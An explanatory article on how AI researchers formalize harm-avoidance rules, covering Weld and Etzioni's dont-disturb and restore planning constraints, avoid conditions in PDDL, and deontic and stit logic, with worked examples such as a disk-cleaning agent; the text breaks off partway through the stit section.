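# Formalizing harm-avoidance rules in AI planning and deontic logic

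## What a formal harm-avoidance rule is

A formal harm-avoidance rule is a rule against causing harm, written in a language precise enough for a program to work out whether a course of action breaks it. Researchers in artificial intelligence have written such rules since the 1990s, and many of them started from a sentence in Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) traces the laws to 1940, when Asimov worked them out with the editor John W. Campbell. They first appeared in print in Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround".

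The First Law has two halves: "A robot may not injure a human being" and "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm." The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the First or Second.

A robot's mission might be to drive from one city to another, an example from Shea-Blymyer (2021), *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*. The law against injury limits how the robot may carry out that mission, but doesn't determine what the mission is. Such a limit is usually called a norm, which is a single rule that obliges, permits or forbids something.

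### What a program cannot use as it stands

The First Law is easy for people to understand but hard for a programmer to turn into a test, because no sensor detects whether someone has been "injured". Clarke, who treats Asimov's stories as trials of a design, points to a mind-reading robot that counts hurt feelings as injury and therefore tells people whatever they want to hear. Tait (2025), in *Vindicating the Three Laws of Robotics*, takes the same problem to an absurd conclusion. Almost anything a robot does might annoy somebody, and annoyance is a form of psychological distress, so if distress is harm, the robot is never allowed to do anything.

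The term "human being" is no safer. Clarke observes that a designer could describe humans to a robot by skin colour, height or accent, and the law would then protect only the people who fit the description. Real robots have used cruder tests. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, the rescue roboticist Robin Murphy recalls a researcher who told the press that a robot met the First Law because it could avoid people, when it was in fact avoiding heat sources. A robot using that test would mistake a radiator for a person and might fail to detect someone in an insulated suit.

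The phrase "through inaction" concerns what a program didn't do, so a record of its actions isn't enough to apply it. The program needs a list of the other things it could have done and some way to predict how each would have turned out.

### The planning view

Planning is the branch of AI that studies programs that choose a sequence of actions in advance. Its basic format goes back to STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed in 1971. A fluent is a basic fact about the world that actions can make true or false. A state lists every fluent that is true at one moment. An action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. Fluents not listed in the effects stay the same. A goal describes part of a state, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one where the goal holds.

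Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, supply a good case to try this on. Someone tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%. The agent succeeds, by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had copied to tape. A stripped-down version needs three fluents ("paper.tex exists", "a copy of paper.tex is on tape", "disk use is below 90%") and two actions:

| Action | Precondition | Effects |
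|---|---|---|
| archive paper.tex | paper.tex exists | a copy of paper.tex is on tape |
| rm paper.tex (delete it) | paper.tex exists | paper.tex does not exist; disk use is below 90% |

Three fluents allow eight possible states. In the starting state the file exists, there is no copy on tape, and the disk is too full. The goal concerns only the disk, so deleting the file is a complete one-action plan. Archiving the file and then deleting it is a two-action plan, and its final state differs only in that there is a copy on tape. Nothing in the goal favours the longer plan, so a planner that looks for short plans will delete the file without archiving it, and the paper will be lost.

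A harm-avoidance rule here is an extra condition that separates the two plans. Weld and Etzioni's main version is the dont-disturb constraint, which forbids any action in a plan from making a protected condition false if it was true at the start. They also adopted the standard simplifications of classical planning: the agent knows the starting state completely and correctly, only the agent changes the world, and every action has exactly the effects in its description.

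### "Always" and "never"

A word like "never" applies to a whole run, meaning everything that happens from the start of a plan onwards, rather than to a single moment. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) gives the definition most of this literature relies on. If p is a condition that is true or false at each moment, then "never p", written □¬p, is true of a run if p is false at every moment in it. A plan may allow many runs, and it has the property only if all of them do.

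Let "lost" mean that paper.tex does not exist and no copy is on tape. The longer plan passes through three states:

| Moment | File exists | Copy on tape | Disk below 90% | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | yes | no | no | no |
| After archive | yes | yes | no | no |
| After rm | no | yes | yes | no |

"Never lost" holds for this run but not for the one-action plan, which goes from the first row straight to a state with no file and no copy. The plan would still violate the property if the agent later retyped the whole paper from memory, because a single state in which the paper is lost is enough. A rule about the final state alone would allow the agent to lose the paper and then retype it, and designers have to choose which of the two rules they mean.

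Gordon also uses properties with "eventually". In one example, two rovers and a lander work on another planet, and whenever the far rover delivers samples, the lander must eventually receive a delivery. This is written □(p → ◇q), which means that at every moment, if the trigger p occurs, then the response q occurs at that moment or some later one. A usable rule for the rescue half of the First Law would also need a deadline, because help that arrives a week late satisfies "if a human is in danger, the robot eventually helps".

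The rescue half is harder in another way, as Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) show in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*. They define two principles and apply both to the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person.

Under their do-no-harm principle, a plan fails if skipping one or more of its actions would have prevented some harm in its final state. Pulling the lever fails because the one person would otherwise have lived. Doing nothing always passes because an empty plan has no actions to skip.

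Their "Asimovian" principle also covers harm through inaction. A plan is impermissible if its final state contains any harm that another available plan would have avoided. The bystander therefore has no permissible plan, because pulling the lever would have saved the five and doing nothing would have saved the one. This happens because the principle applies to each harm separately, without weighing five deaths against one, which is a fairly literal reading of what Asimov wrote.

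### Obligatory, permitted, forbidden

Logicians came at the First Law from its verb, "may not". Deontic logic is the branch of logic with operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. It needs only one of them as a starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes the usual choice, which is to begin with "it is obligatory that p" (here O p) and define the other two:

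- p is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory: F p = O¬p.
- p is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory: P p = ¬O¬p.

So if it is obligatory that the paper not get lost, losing it is forbidden and therefore not permitted. Anything neither obligatory nor forbidden is optional. The traditional scheme puts everything into exactly one of these three categories, which works only if obligations never conflict. Standard deontic logic (SDL), the simplest common system, assumes that they never do.

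These definitions copy the older logic of necessity and possibility almost symbol for symbol. The important exception is that something obligatory may well not happen, whereas anything necessary is true. Shea-Blymyer illustrates the difference with a car that should stop at a stop sign. If "should" meant necessity, the car would stop in every possible situation and nobody could ever break the rule, but a car whose brakes have failed does break it.

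A limit on plans behaves more like a necessity than an obligation. The planner rejects every plan that would violate the limit, so it doesn't cover situations where a violation has already happened. An obligation still holds after someone breaks it, so a logician can work out what the agent ought to do next.

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, sketch the kind of formula the First Law would need:

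∀x ∀y ∀p ((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → ⊙ₓ¬p))

The formula means that for any robot x, any human y and any state of affairs p, if p is injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that p does not come about. The symbol ⊙ₓ assigns the duty to a particular robot, which plain "it ought to be that" does not do. The formula covers both halves of the law because it applies no matter who or what would bring p about. But it still contains the words that caused trouble in English, Human and Injurious. These are predicates, symbols for a property or a relation, and until someone supplies a test for each one, the formula is no easier to apply than Asimov's sentence.

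### The four questions of 1994

Weld and Etzioni organised their paper around four questions, and most later work answers one or more of them:

1. How should one formalize the notion of harm?
2. How can an agent avoid harmful actions without an impractical amount of computation?
3. What should an agent do when its goals conflict with the need to avoid harm?
4. When should an agent stop a human from harming herself?

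Weld and Etzioni had technical proposals for the first three but were doubtful about the fourth. Simple versions already exist, such as a prompt to confirm that a user really wants to delete all her files. More ambitious versions are difficult because the agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do. It might undo a change that someone made on purpose, or tidy up around a person who is still working, and they expected users to find this extremely annoying. An agent with incomplete information might also spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent instead of doing useful work.

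Weld and Etzioni's paper, subtitled "a call to arms", argues that before anyone releases autonomous agents into the world, there should be a "credible and computationally tractable means of making them obey Asimov's First Law."

### Why formal, and who took it up

The main attraction of a formal rule is that people can check it before the machine acts. Bringsjord and colleagues compare trusting software because it passes tests with trusting it because someone has proved it will behave as intended. A program can pass every test and still fail the next time it runs. Gordon gives a practical reason to check early. If a designer instead blocks a forbidden action when the agent attempts it, the plan may no longer be a good one without that action. But a proof covers only the formal description of the robot and its surroundings, so an action with a wrong list of effects can pass the check and still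 hurt someone.

Bringsjord and colleagues' second reason was that machines could not work directly with English, which no longer holds. Tait notes that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a "constitution" of explicit principles, and those principles are in ordinary prose. Such training can make good behaviour more likely, but it gives no proof about the next action, so it doesn't affect the argument from proof.

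Deontic logic predates this work on machines. Ernst Mally published a symbolic version in 1926, and Georg Henrik von Wright established the field in 1951. AI planning researchers took up the First Law in the 1990s with Weld and Etzioni's paper, and researchers on autonomous agents followed around 2000. Gordon, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, judged the law "too general for direct implementation" and replaced it with narrow properties such as "Never delete a user's file". Her method checks agents' plans before release and again after the agents learn, using model checking, which automatically searches every reachable state for a violation. In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2001), Pynadath and Tambe responded explicitly to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms. They used Markov decision processes, which model decisions where each action has a known probability of leading to each next state,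 and added four types of safety constraint that forbid or require particular behaviour.

Logicians, including Bringsjord and colleagues, took up the problem in the mid-2000s, and the work has continued. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) uses Asimov's laws, "despite their obvious shortcomings", as a test code for a governor program that ranks the tasks open to a robot. The verification covered every possible combination of labels on the candidate tasks. Tait's 2025 paper rewrites all three laws in mathematical notation. It replaces "harm" with expected physical and psychological damage above a threshold, and leaves each country's legal authorities to set that threshold.

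## Writing the rule as a limit on plans

The disk-cleaning agent is one of two cautionary examples in Weld and Etzioni's paper. In the other, a construction robot fills a pothole as ordered, then leaves its steamroller, some chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

The two cases call for rules of different strength. An agent should never delete the only copy of a paper, even if that means disobeying an order, and Weld and Etzioni wrote this kind of rule as a dont-disturb constraint. A steamroller may stand on the road during the work if the robot moves it afterwards, and they wrote this kind of rule as a restore constraint, under which a condition that was true at the start should be true again when the plan ends.

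### The alternatives they rejected

The most common way to tell an agent about harm was, and still is, a utility function, which ranks possible states of the world from better to worse. Weld and Etzioni objected that this takes too much computation. A planner with a goal can stop at the first plan that reaches it, but a planner with a utility function usually looks for the best plan and in the worst case has to examine every plan to find it. They preferred an agent that would accept any plan that reached the goal within its limits. They admitted that such limits can express less than utilities can. For example, a limit can forbid losing either of two files, but it can't represent one loss as twice as bad as the other. The two approaches can also be combined. In 2001, *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* modified the standard algorithms for finding the best policy in a Markov decision process so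 that the policy also obeys safety constraints, and proved the modified algorithm correct.

General temporal logic was the second candidate. It would let a designer state almost any condition about what may happen and when, and the agent would have to prove each action harmless before taking it. Weld and Etzioni called this elegant but computationally intractable. A few planners of the time accepted temporal goals, but they also seemed too slow.

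The third option was to use no explicit description of harm. Reactive agents respond directly to what they sense instead of planning ahead, and careful engineering might make all their responses safe. But an engineer would have to repeat that work for every goal the agent might receive and for every user with a different idea of harm.

So they kept the planner and restricted what a designer could say about harm enough that checking it took little computation. They meant the result to show what technical problems the First Law raises and how someone might solve them, and did not present it as the right way to formalize the law.

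### The definition of dont-disturb

A dont-disturb constraint contains one logical sentence, C. This is the one that protects files without a backup:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and isa(f, file) is true if f exists as a file on the disk. The variable f stands for any object, so the sentence means "f has a copy on tape, or f is still a file". Replacing f with a particular object gives an instance of the sentence, such as "paper.tex has a copy on tape, or paper.tex is still a file".

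Let W₀ describe the starting state and let Wⱼ describe the state after the j-th action in a plan of n actions. Let θ be a substitution, meaning a choice of objects for the variables, and let Cθ be the instance that results. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every θ:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means that the sentence on its right follows from the description on its left. Under this formula, any instance of C that held at the start must still hold after every action. If the plan leaves the order of some actions open, this requirement applies to every order the plan allows.

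The instance for paper.tex holds at the start because the file exists. Deleting the file before archiving it makes the instance false, so the one-action plan breaks the constraint. Archiving first keeps the instance true throughout, because a copy is on tape by the time the file is deleted.

An instance that was already false at the start gets no protection. Weld and Etzioni give the example of a constraint that all files belonging to a user called Gore be read-protected. The agent may not make any of Gore's protected files readable. But if a file named .plan is readable when the agent starts, the agent may leave it readable, because the constraint does not require it to repair existing violations.

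A printer is neither a file nor on tape, so the backup sentence is false of it from the beginning and the constraint does not apply to it. The sentence is also initially false of a file that the agent creates halfway through a plan, so the agent may delete that file without a backup. This is convenient for temporary files, but it leaves a new file unprotected if it turns out to matter.

### The planner's test

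Weld and Etzioni added their test to an existing kind of planner, the leading example of which was UCPOP. Such a planner looks for an action that achieves the goal, turns that action's preconditions into subgoals, and looks for actions to achieve those. Penberthy and Weld proved in *UCPOP* that their planner is sound, meaning that any plan it returns will work, and complete, meaning that it finds a plan if one exists.

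The test runs each time the planner is about to add an action. The planner compares every effect of the action with every dont-disturb constraint, using a function called violation. The function returns the conditions under which the effect would break the constraint. With P, Q and R standing for any three fluents, the possible results look like this:

| Effect | Constraint | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
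| R | P ∨ Q | False | There is no conflict |
| ¬P | P | True | The effect always breaks the constraint |
| ¬P | P ∨ Q | ¬Q | The effect breaks the constraint if Q is false |

If the result is False for every pair, the planner adds the action. Otherwise it has to apply one of four repairs.

The planner can disavow the problem if the effect was already true at the start. For example, when an agent deletes a temporary file that it made itself, the file no longer exists, but it didn't exist at the start either. As Weld and Etzioni state it, however, this repair is too permissive. Suppose a file exists only on tape when the agent begins. The agent copies it to the disk, erases the tape and then deletes the disk copy. The repair allows the deletion because the file wasn't on the disk at the start. Yet the file is gone, and the plan has broken the constraint as they define it. A safe version would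 check that the whole instance of C was false at the start.

If the harmful effect happens only under some condition, the planner can confront the problem by making sure that condition is false. A well-known planning example involves a briefcase that carries along whatever is inside it. In the version in *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), the manual for what became the standard planning language, the briefcase has to go to the office, but the paycheck inside it has to stay at home. If a dont-disturb constraint protects "the paycheck is at home", moving the briefcase threatens it only if the paycheck is inside. The planner can keep the move and add a subgoal that the paycheck not be in the briefcase at that moment. The finished plan begins by taking the paycheck out.

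The planner can evade the problem if the constraint contains an "or". When violation returns ¬Q, the effect is harmless as long as Q is true after the action. The planner works out what must be true before the action for Q to be true after it, a step called regression, and adds that condition as a subgoal. The threatening effect still happens, but the constraint stays true in another way. Confronting, by contrast, prevents the effect.

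If none of this works, the planner must reject the action and go back to look for another way to achieve the same subgoal. The agent refuses the user's order only when it has no safe way left to carry it out.

The planner often adds an action before deciding which object to apply it to. When it does, violation may return a condition that is stricter than necessary. Any plan the planner produces is still safe, but it may fail to find a safe plan when one exists. Weld and Etzioni believed that fixing this would make violation take exponential time in the worst case.

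### Working through the disk example

The user wants disk use below 90%. At the start, `paper.tex` exists and has no copy on tape. The planner determines that `rm paper.tex` would achieve the goal and tests the command's two effects against the backup constraint.

The effect on disk use can't conflict with the constraint, which doesn't mention disk use, so violation returns False. The other effect is ¬isa(paper.tex, file). Here violation returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex), which means that deleting the file breaks the constraint if there is no copy on tape. The planner now tries the repairs:

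1. Disavowing fails because paper.tex exists at the start, so its absence would be a new change.
2. Confronting fails because rm deletes the file unconditionally. There is no condition for the planner to block.
3. Evading is possible. The planner needs written.to.tape(paper.tex) to be true after the deletion. Since rm doesn't affect the tape, it is enough for this to be true beforehand, and the planner adds it as a subgoal.
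4. Refusing is also possible. The planner would then drop rm paper.tex and look for some other way to free space.

If the planner evades, it finds that the action `archive paper.tex` achieves the new subgoal. It must test this action against the constraint too, but copying the file to tape can only help keep the constraint true. The action requires that the file exist, which it does at the start. The finished plan is to archive the file and then delete it.

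If the agent refuses instead, whether it can still meet the user's request depends on what else it can do. Compressing some files or deleting one that is already on tape might be enough. With only the two actions in this example, the agent would have to turn down the request. It would also have to do so if a broken tape drive made archiving impossible. The constraint doesn't favour archiving over refusing, because both leave the paper intact.

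### What the test costs

Each call to violation takes O(ec) time, so the time grows at most in proportion to e times c. Here e is the number of basic statements in the action's effects, and c is the number in the constraint once it is rewritten as a series of "or" clauses joined by "and". The action rm paper.tex has two effects and the backup constraint has two parts, so the test takes about four comparisons. Checking an action with 10 effects against 50 constraints of four parts each takes about 10 × 4 × 50 = 2,000 comparisons, which is very little work for a computer. A complicated constraint may take much longer to check than its original length suggests, because rewriting it in this form may make it much longer.

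Most of the repairs are also fast. Disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the starting state, confronting takes time proportional to the size of the condition on the effect, and refusing takes constant time. Evading takes as long as the regression.

Weld and Etzioni could not bound the number of plans the planner would have to examine. Refusing an action removes an option, which sometimes shortens the search. But if that action was part of the only short plan, the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe one, and it may never stop. Their polynomial-time result therefore covers only detecting that an action is dangerous, not finding a safe alternative or showing that none exists.

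### Cleaning up afterwards

A dont-disturb constraint is too strong for many everyday conditions. A software agent that searches old mail has to decompress the files first, and nobody minds as long as it compresses them again. The constraint restore(compressed(f)) expresses this. With G for the user's goal and Wₙ for the state after the last action, the plan satisfies restore(C) if, for every θ:

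if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

The rule applies only to the final state. The second part, G ⊨ ¬Cθ, makes an exception where the goal contradicts the constraint. For example, if the user asks for an uncompressed copy of one file, the agent does not have to compress that file again.

User goals override restore constraints because Weld and Etzioni regarded tidiness as a background wish that a direct order may outweigh. Dont-disturb constraints override user goals, so safety ranks strictly above the user's order, which ranks strictly above tidiness. Their definition doesn't quite match the reason they give for it. In one of their examples, the agent can carry out an order only by leaving a file uncompressed, although compression isn't part of the order. The agent should go ahead, but the finished plan still violates restore(C) under their definition because the goal doesn't logically contradict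 the constraint.

The planner handles restore constraints in two phases. First it finds a safe plan for the user's goal, ignoring the restore constraints. Then it uses violation to check each effect of the plan's actions against each restore constraint. If an effect makes a condition false that was true at the start, the planner adds a cleanup goal. When an effect covers many objects, the planner adds a separate cleanup goal for each object whose original condition changed. For example, decompressing a whole folder produces one cleanup goal for each file that was compressed before.

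The planner then tries to extend the plan to achieve the cleanup goals. Cleaning can make a mess too, for example when wiping a countertop drops crumbs on a clean floor, so the planner tests the new actions the same way. It can sweep the floor afterwards or catch the crumbs as they fall. If it runs out of ways to achieve one cleanup goal, it abandons that goal and moves on to the next.

This procedure can miss tidy plans because the planner chooses its main actions before it accounts for tidiness. Suppose a robot can get at the contents of a jar by unscrewing the lid or by smashing the glass. If it chooses smashing in the first phase, no action in the second phase will restore the jar, even though a tidy plan was available. The planner could revise its first choice, but in the worst case it would then search every possible way of achieving the goal.

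Weld and Etzioni did not run into this problem in the cases they looked at, and they offered two explanations. Most actions in file systems and kitchens are reversible, often because people have provided a way to undo them, such as a dishwasher or an inverse command. They also conjectured that a planner can usually achieve cleanup goals in any order without undoing earlier ones. If both are true, the extra work grows only in proportion to the number of cleanup goals. But cleanup is unusually easy in these environments, and the oil slick on the highway would be a harder test. If a cleanup goal is impossible, the planner might also search forever instead of abandoning it.

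An agent can't restore some of the things it uses up, such as the eggs in an omelette. For valuable resources, Weld and Etzioni suggested a further constraint, min-consume. They had no efficient way to enforce it, since finding the plan that consumes the least may require the agent to compare all possible plans. Requiring the agent to minimize every side effect leads to the same comparison and raises other difficulties in defining harm.

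### Why the constraints never conflict

Any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, because an agent that does nothing leaves every protected condition as it was and so satisfies them all. A designer can therefore add a new constraint without checking it against the old ones.

Rules that require a condition to hold over some period can contradict each other, as "the door is always locked" and "the door is always unlocked" do. Weld and Etzioni point out that the consistency of a set of such rules is undecidable in general, so no program can determine it correctly in every case. The two rules about the door are compatible if they are written as dont-disturb constraints. If the door is locked at the start, the agent must not unlock it, and the other constraint has no effect.

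Their example is dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), where ∧ means "and". They read it as an order not to change P for any object. Taken literally, their definition means this constraint rules out nothing, because P(x) and ¬P(x) are never both true at the start. Writing dont-disturb(P(x)) and dont-disturb(¬P(x)) as separate constraints does forbid changing P for any object.

Consistency guarantees only that the agent can obey the constraints, and obeying them may leave it unable to do much else. If both kinds of constraint covered every fluent, the agent could not change anything, even temporarily.

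It also depends on the agent being responsible only for its own actions. Weld and Etzioni call an agent vigilant if it prevents a human from harming herself. They considered adding an argument to each constraint to specify whose actions the agent should watch. If the argument is self, the constraint works as before. If it is Sam, the agent also cleans up after Sam and tries to stop Sam from violating safety constraints. If it is everyone, the agent does this for all other agents.

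If the rule also counts harm through inaction, an agent can no longer obey it simply by doing nothing. If Sam starts to delete a file that has no backup, an agent that stands by breaks the rule. If Sam and a colleague start to delete two different files at the same moment, and the agent has time to stop only one of them, it will break the rule whatever it does. The trolley problem has the same structure under such a rule. Once such conflicts are possible, somebody has to decide which duty comes first.

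These conflicts add to the three practical problems that made Weld and Etzioni doubt vigilance: the agent doesn't know other people's aims, a vigilant agent would annoy users, and looking for danger takes time away from useful work. In *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, Alvarez, Berge and colleagues later looked for further difficulties by simulating an agent that follows the law while looking after an accident-prone human.

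### What the guarantee assumes

A plan that passes Weld and Etzioni's test is safe only if the simplifying assumptions of classical planning hold. One of these assumptions is that only the agent changes the world. This rules out changes made by Sam, so the proposal for vigilance already goes beyond the classical planning framework in which it appears.

Weld and Etzioni also assume that each action happens as a single indivisible step and that its description lists every fluent it changes. Writing such complete descriptions is a lot of work. Many systems of logic let a program infer indirect effects from general rules, such as "a block is clear if nothing is on top of it", but Weld and Etzioni ban such rules to keep reasoning simple. If an action moves block A from block B to block C, its description must therefore state that A is no longer on B and that B is now clear. The description must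 also include any harmful effects. If the description of "delete folder" mentions the folder but not the files inside it, violation will find no conflict with the backup constraint, and the planner will approve the action.

Weld and Etzioni most wanted to weaken the assumptions that the agent has complete information and that only the agent changes the world. The difficulty in doing so lies in predicting the effects of actions.

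### From dont-disturb to conditions to avoid

The backup rule soon reached PDDL, the standard planning language. The 1998 PDDL manual, which Weld co-wrote with Ghallab and others, includes an optional field for safety constraints and illustrates it with the rule about files and tape. As in the 1994 paper, only new violations count, but a plan may now break a safety constraint along the way as long as the constraint is true again at the end. Unlike the original dont-disturb constraint, this version would let the agent delete paper.tex and retype it.

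PDDL3, a later version of the language, can restrict the whole sequence of states a plan produces. The simplest restriction in *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of planning, is Always(φ), which means φ must never be false. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) gives the example that no block may ever sit on top of a fragile block. Such rules also apply to the starting state, so if one of Gore's files is readable at the start, no plan can satisfy "all of Gore's files are always read-protected".

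In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) studied the same restriction in its negative form. An avoid condition φ is a formula that must be false at the start and after every action. A designer can translate a dont-disturb constraint into this form by listing all the instances of C that are true at the start. The avoid condition is then "at least one of these instances is false". This works because classical planning assumes the agent knows the starting state completely.

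The simplest way to enforce an avoid condition φ is to add "φ is false" to the precondition of every action and to the goal, so that an ordinary planner can solve the task. This works in theory, but Steinmetz and colleagues found it very slow. Before searching, a planner expands general formulas into simpler ones about particular objects, which can make a complicated condition exponentially longer. With this method, the planner has to expand φ for every action.

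They tried two other translations. One adds a small automaton that checks φ between actions and blocks the plan if φ is ever true. The other defines a new fact, "avoid", that is true whenever φ is, so each action needs only the short precondition "not avoid". A more direct method leaves the planning problem unchanged and discards any state in which φ is true as soon as the search reaches it.

A planner that discards states where the rule has already been broken can still keep states from which every path to the goal breaks it. Suppose a robot has to open a door, the only key is in another room, and the avoid condition is "the robot has entered that room". The robot hasn't broken the rule at the start, but it can't open the door without breaking it. A planner that checks only the current state may try thousands of irrelevant actions before it finds that no plan satisfies the rule.

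Steinmetz and colleagues therefore developed two ways to recognise doomed states early. The first uses traps, which are sets of states from which no path reaches the goal without making φ true. When the planner finds doomed states, it identifies the facts responsible and discards every later state that shares them. The second, abstraction, groups similar states together and searches the much smaller map of groups. If every route from a group to the goal passes through a group in which φ is always true, all the states in the first group are doomed. A coarse map can contain false routes. In the example, it might ignore who has the key and let the robot through the door without it. The planner removes the false route by splitting the group into states where the robot has the key and states where it doesn't.

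The experiments used 573 tasks that had a safe plan and 290 that had none, with a limit of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory for each. The first column of results is for planners that may return any safe plan, not necessarily the cheapest:

| Method | Found a safe plan (of 573) | Proved there was none (of 290) |
|---|---|---|
| Add "φ is false" to every action | 43 | 37 |
| Automaton | 93 | 40 |
| New fact "avoid" | 152 | 65 |
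| Discard states where φ is true | 271 | 83 |
| Discard these and use the best combination of traps | 279 | 139 |

The first translation and the direct method enforce the same rule, yet one solved over six times as many solvable tasks as the other. Recognising doomed states hardly helped on tasks that had a safe plan, but it raised the number of proofs that no safe plan exists by about two thirds. A harm-avoiding agent ought to refuse when there is no safe plan, and Weld and Etzioni had warned that their planner might never stop in such cases.

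The benchmarks partly account for this difference. Steinmetz and colleagues produced many of the unsolvable tasks by forbidding combinations of roads in transport problems until no safe plan was left, so reasoning about the forbidden roads was bound to help. In three of their other domains, φ ruled out only states where it was already true, so looking ahead for doomed states was wasted effort.

### Actions with several possible outcomes

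Later work applies avoid conditions to problems where an action can have more than one outcome. The agent can see which outcome occurred but can't predict it, so it needs a policy, which gives an action for each state it may reach. In *Shielded FOND*, Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues look for policies that reach a goal while obeying a rule called a shield. The rule may refer to the past and must hold at every moment, such as "if the file is gone now, then a copy was on tape at some earlier moment". Such rules can express every property of a finite run that, once broken, stays broken whatever happens next.

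Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, ask from which states an agent can be sure of avoiding failure. They give each failure state the value 1 and calculate the value of any other state s as follows:

V(s) = min over actions a of (max over possible outcomes s′ of V(s′))

The value of a state is the minimum, over the available actions, of the value of each action's worst outcome, because the agent chooses the action but not the outcome. A state is safe if its value is 0. Suppose the tape drive sometimes jams and destroys the file it is copying. Archiving a file's only copy then has the value 1, because the file could be lost. The starting state is still safe if the agent can leave the file alone, which has the value 0 but keeps the disk full.

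Schmalz and Jain show that the best earlier algorithm for deciding whether a state is safe can take exponential time, because it may re-explore the same states along every path. In their example, a problem with d layers has 2d + 2 states and 2^d paths, so 20 layers give 42 states and over a million paths. Working backwards from all the failure states takes only linear time, but in practice there are too many unsafe states to process. Their new algorithm takes polynomial time in the worst case. It starts from a given policy and tries to prove that the policy is safe, changing it as little as possible whenever an unsafe state is found. The new algorithm performed about as well as the earlier one on existing benchmarks and scaled exponentially better on a test based on the game Flappy Bird.

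### Language models as planners

Researchers now use the same constraints to check plans that language models write. *SLoSa* (2026) trains a small model to plan for robots, with hard safety rules that the designer states in PDDL3. A separate program first checks that the robot could carry out the whole plan, then checks every state along the way against the rules. Because the plan is already finished, this check can only accept or reject it. Weld and Etzioni's test runs while the planner is still choosing actions, so it can lead to a repair such as archiving the file.

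*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) adds a counter to the description of the world. Each danger that the plan triggers raises the counter, and the plan is safe if it reaches the goal and the final count is no higher than a chosen limit. If losing paper.tex raises the count to one and the limit is zero, retyping the paper doesn't make the plan safe, because the count stays at one. The counter lets a planner enforce a rule about the whole run by checking only the final state. A higher limit allows some dangers, and the designer has to decide how much each one should count.

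## Writing the rule as an obligation

A planner follows a rule by discarding the plans that would break it. Deontic logic instead gives "ought" exact rules of inference, so a program can prove what an agent has a duty to do.

### Standard deontic logic

Bringsjord and colleagues present SDL as three axioms and two rules of inference, and read O P as "it ought to be that P":

| Name | Principle | Plain reading |
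|---|---|---|
| A1 | Every tautology is a theorem | Logic accepts statements that are true by their form alone, such as "it is raining or it is not" |
| A2 | O(P → Q) → (O P → O Q) | If it ought to be that P implies Q, and it ought to be that P, then it ought to be that Q |
| A3 | O P → ¬O¬P | If something ought to be so, it is not the case that its opposite ought to be so |
| Modus ponens | From P and P → Q, infer Q | Given P, and given that P implies Q, conclude Q |
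| Necessitation | From a proof of P, infer O P | Whatever logic alone guarantees also ought to be so |

Necessitation applies only to formulas provable without any facts about the world, such as "the patient is in pain or she is not". We therefore cannot use it to conclude that a patient ought to be in pain from the fact that she is.

Logicians usually interpret O using a set of ideal worlds, in which everyone meets every obligation. O P is true if P holds in all of them. Suppose a patient's medication can arrive either on time or late, and it arrives on time in every ideal world. Then it ought to be that the medication arrives on time. A3 holds because there is at least one ideal world, and the medication can't be both on time and late in that world.

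*Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel* (Murakami, 2007) explains that this meaning has an odd consequence called Ross's paradox. If it ought to be that someone posts a letter, then it ought to be that she posts it or burns it, because "posts it or burns it" is true in every world where she posts it. The weaker duty doesn't cancel the stronger one, so burning the letter is still wrong. But a program that checked derived duties one at a time could burn the letter and count the weaker duty as fulfilled.

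A more basic problem for robots is that O P doesn't mention an agent. If two robots work on the ward, "It ought to be that the medication arrives on time" is true whichever of them has the job, and neither robot can derive from it that it has to act. Deontic operators originally applied to acts. Goranko, in *How deontic logic ought to be*, describes how von Wright later switched to applying them to propositions, partly under the influence of the logic of necessity and possibility, which was growing fast in the 1960s.

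### Seeing to it

The stit operator puts the agent back. Its name comes from "sees to it that", and it grew out of work on action by the philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, give a small example. Jade and Kai are cycling towards each other on a two-lane road, and each can keep to the left or to the right. Their choices allow four possible worlds:

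| World | Jade | Kai | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | left | left | no |
| w2 | right | left | yes |
| w3 | left | right | yes |
| w4 | right | right | no |

A choice is the set of worlds that remain possible once the agent has made it. If Jade keeps left, the world will be w1 or w3, depending on Kai's choice. The formula Δⱼ P, "Jade sees to it that P", is true if P holds in every world that her choice leaves possible. So by keeping left, Jade sees to it that she is on the left. She doesn't see to it that there is no collision, because w3, where they collide, is still possible. Keeping right wouldn't rule out a collision either.

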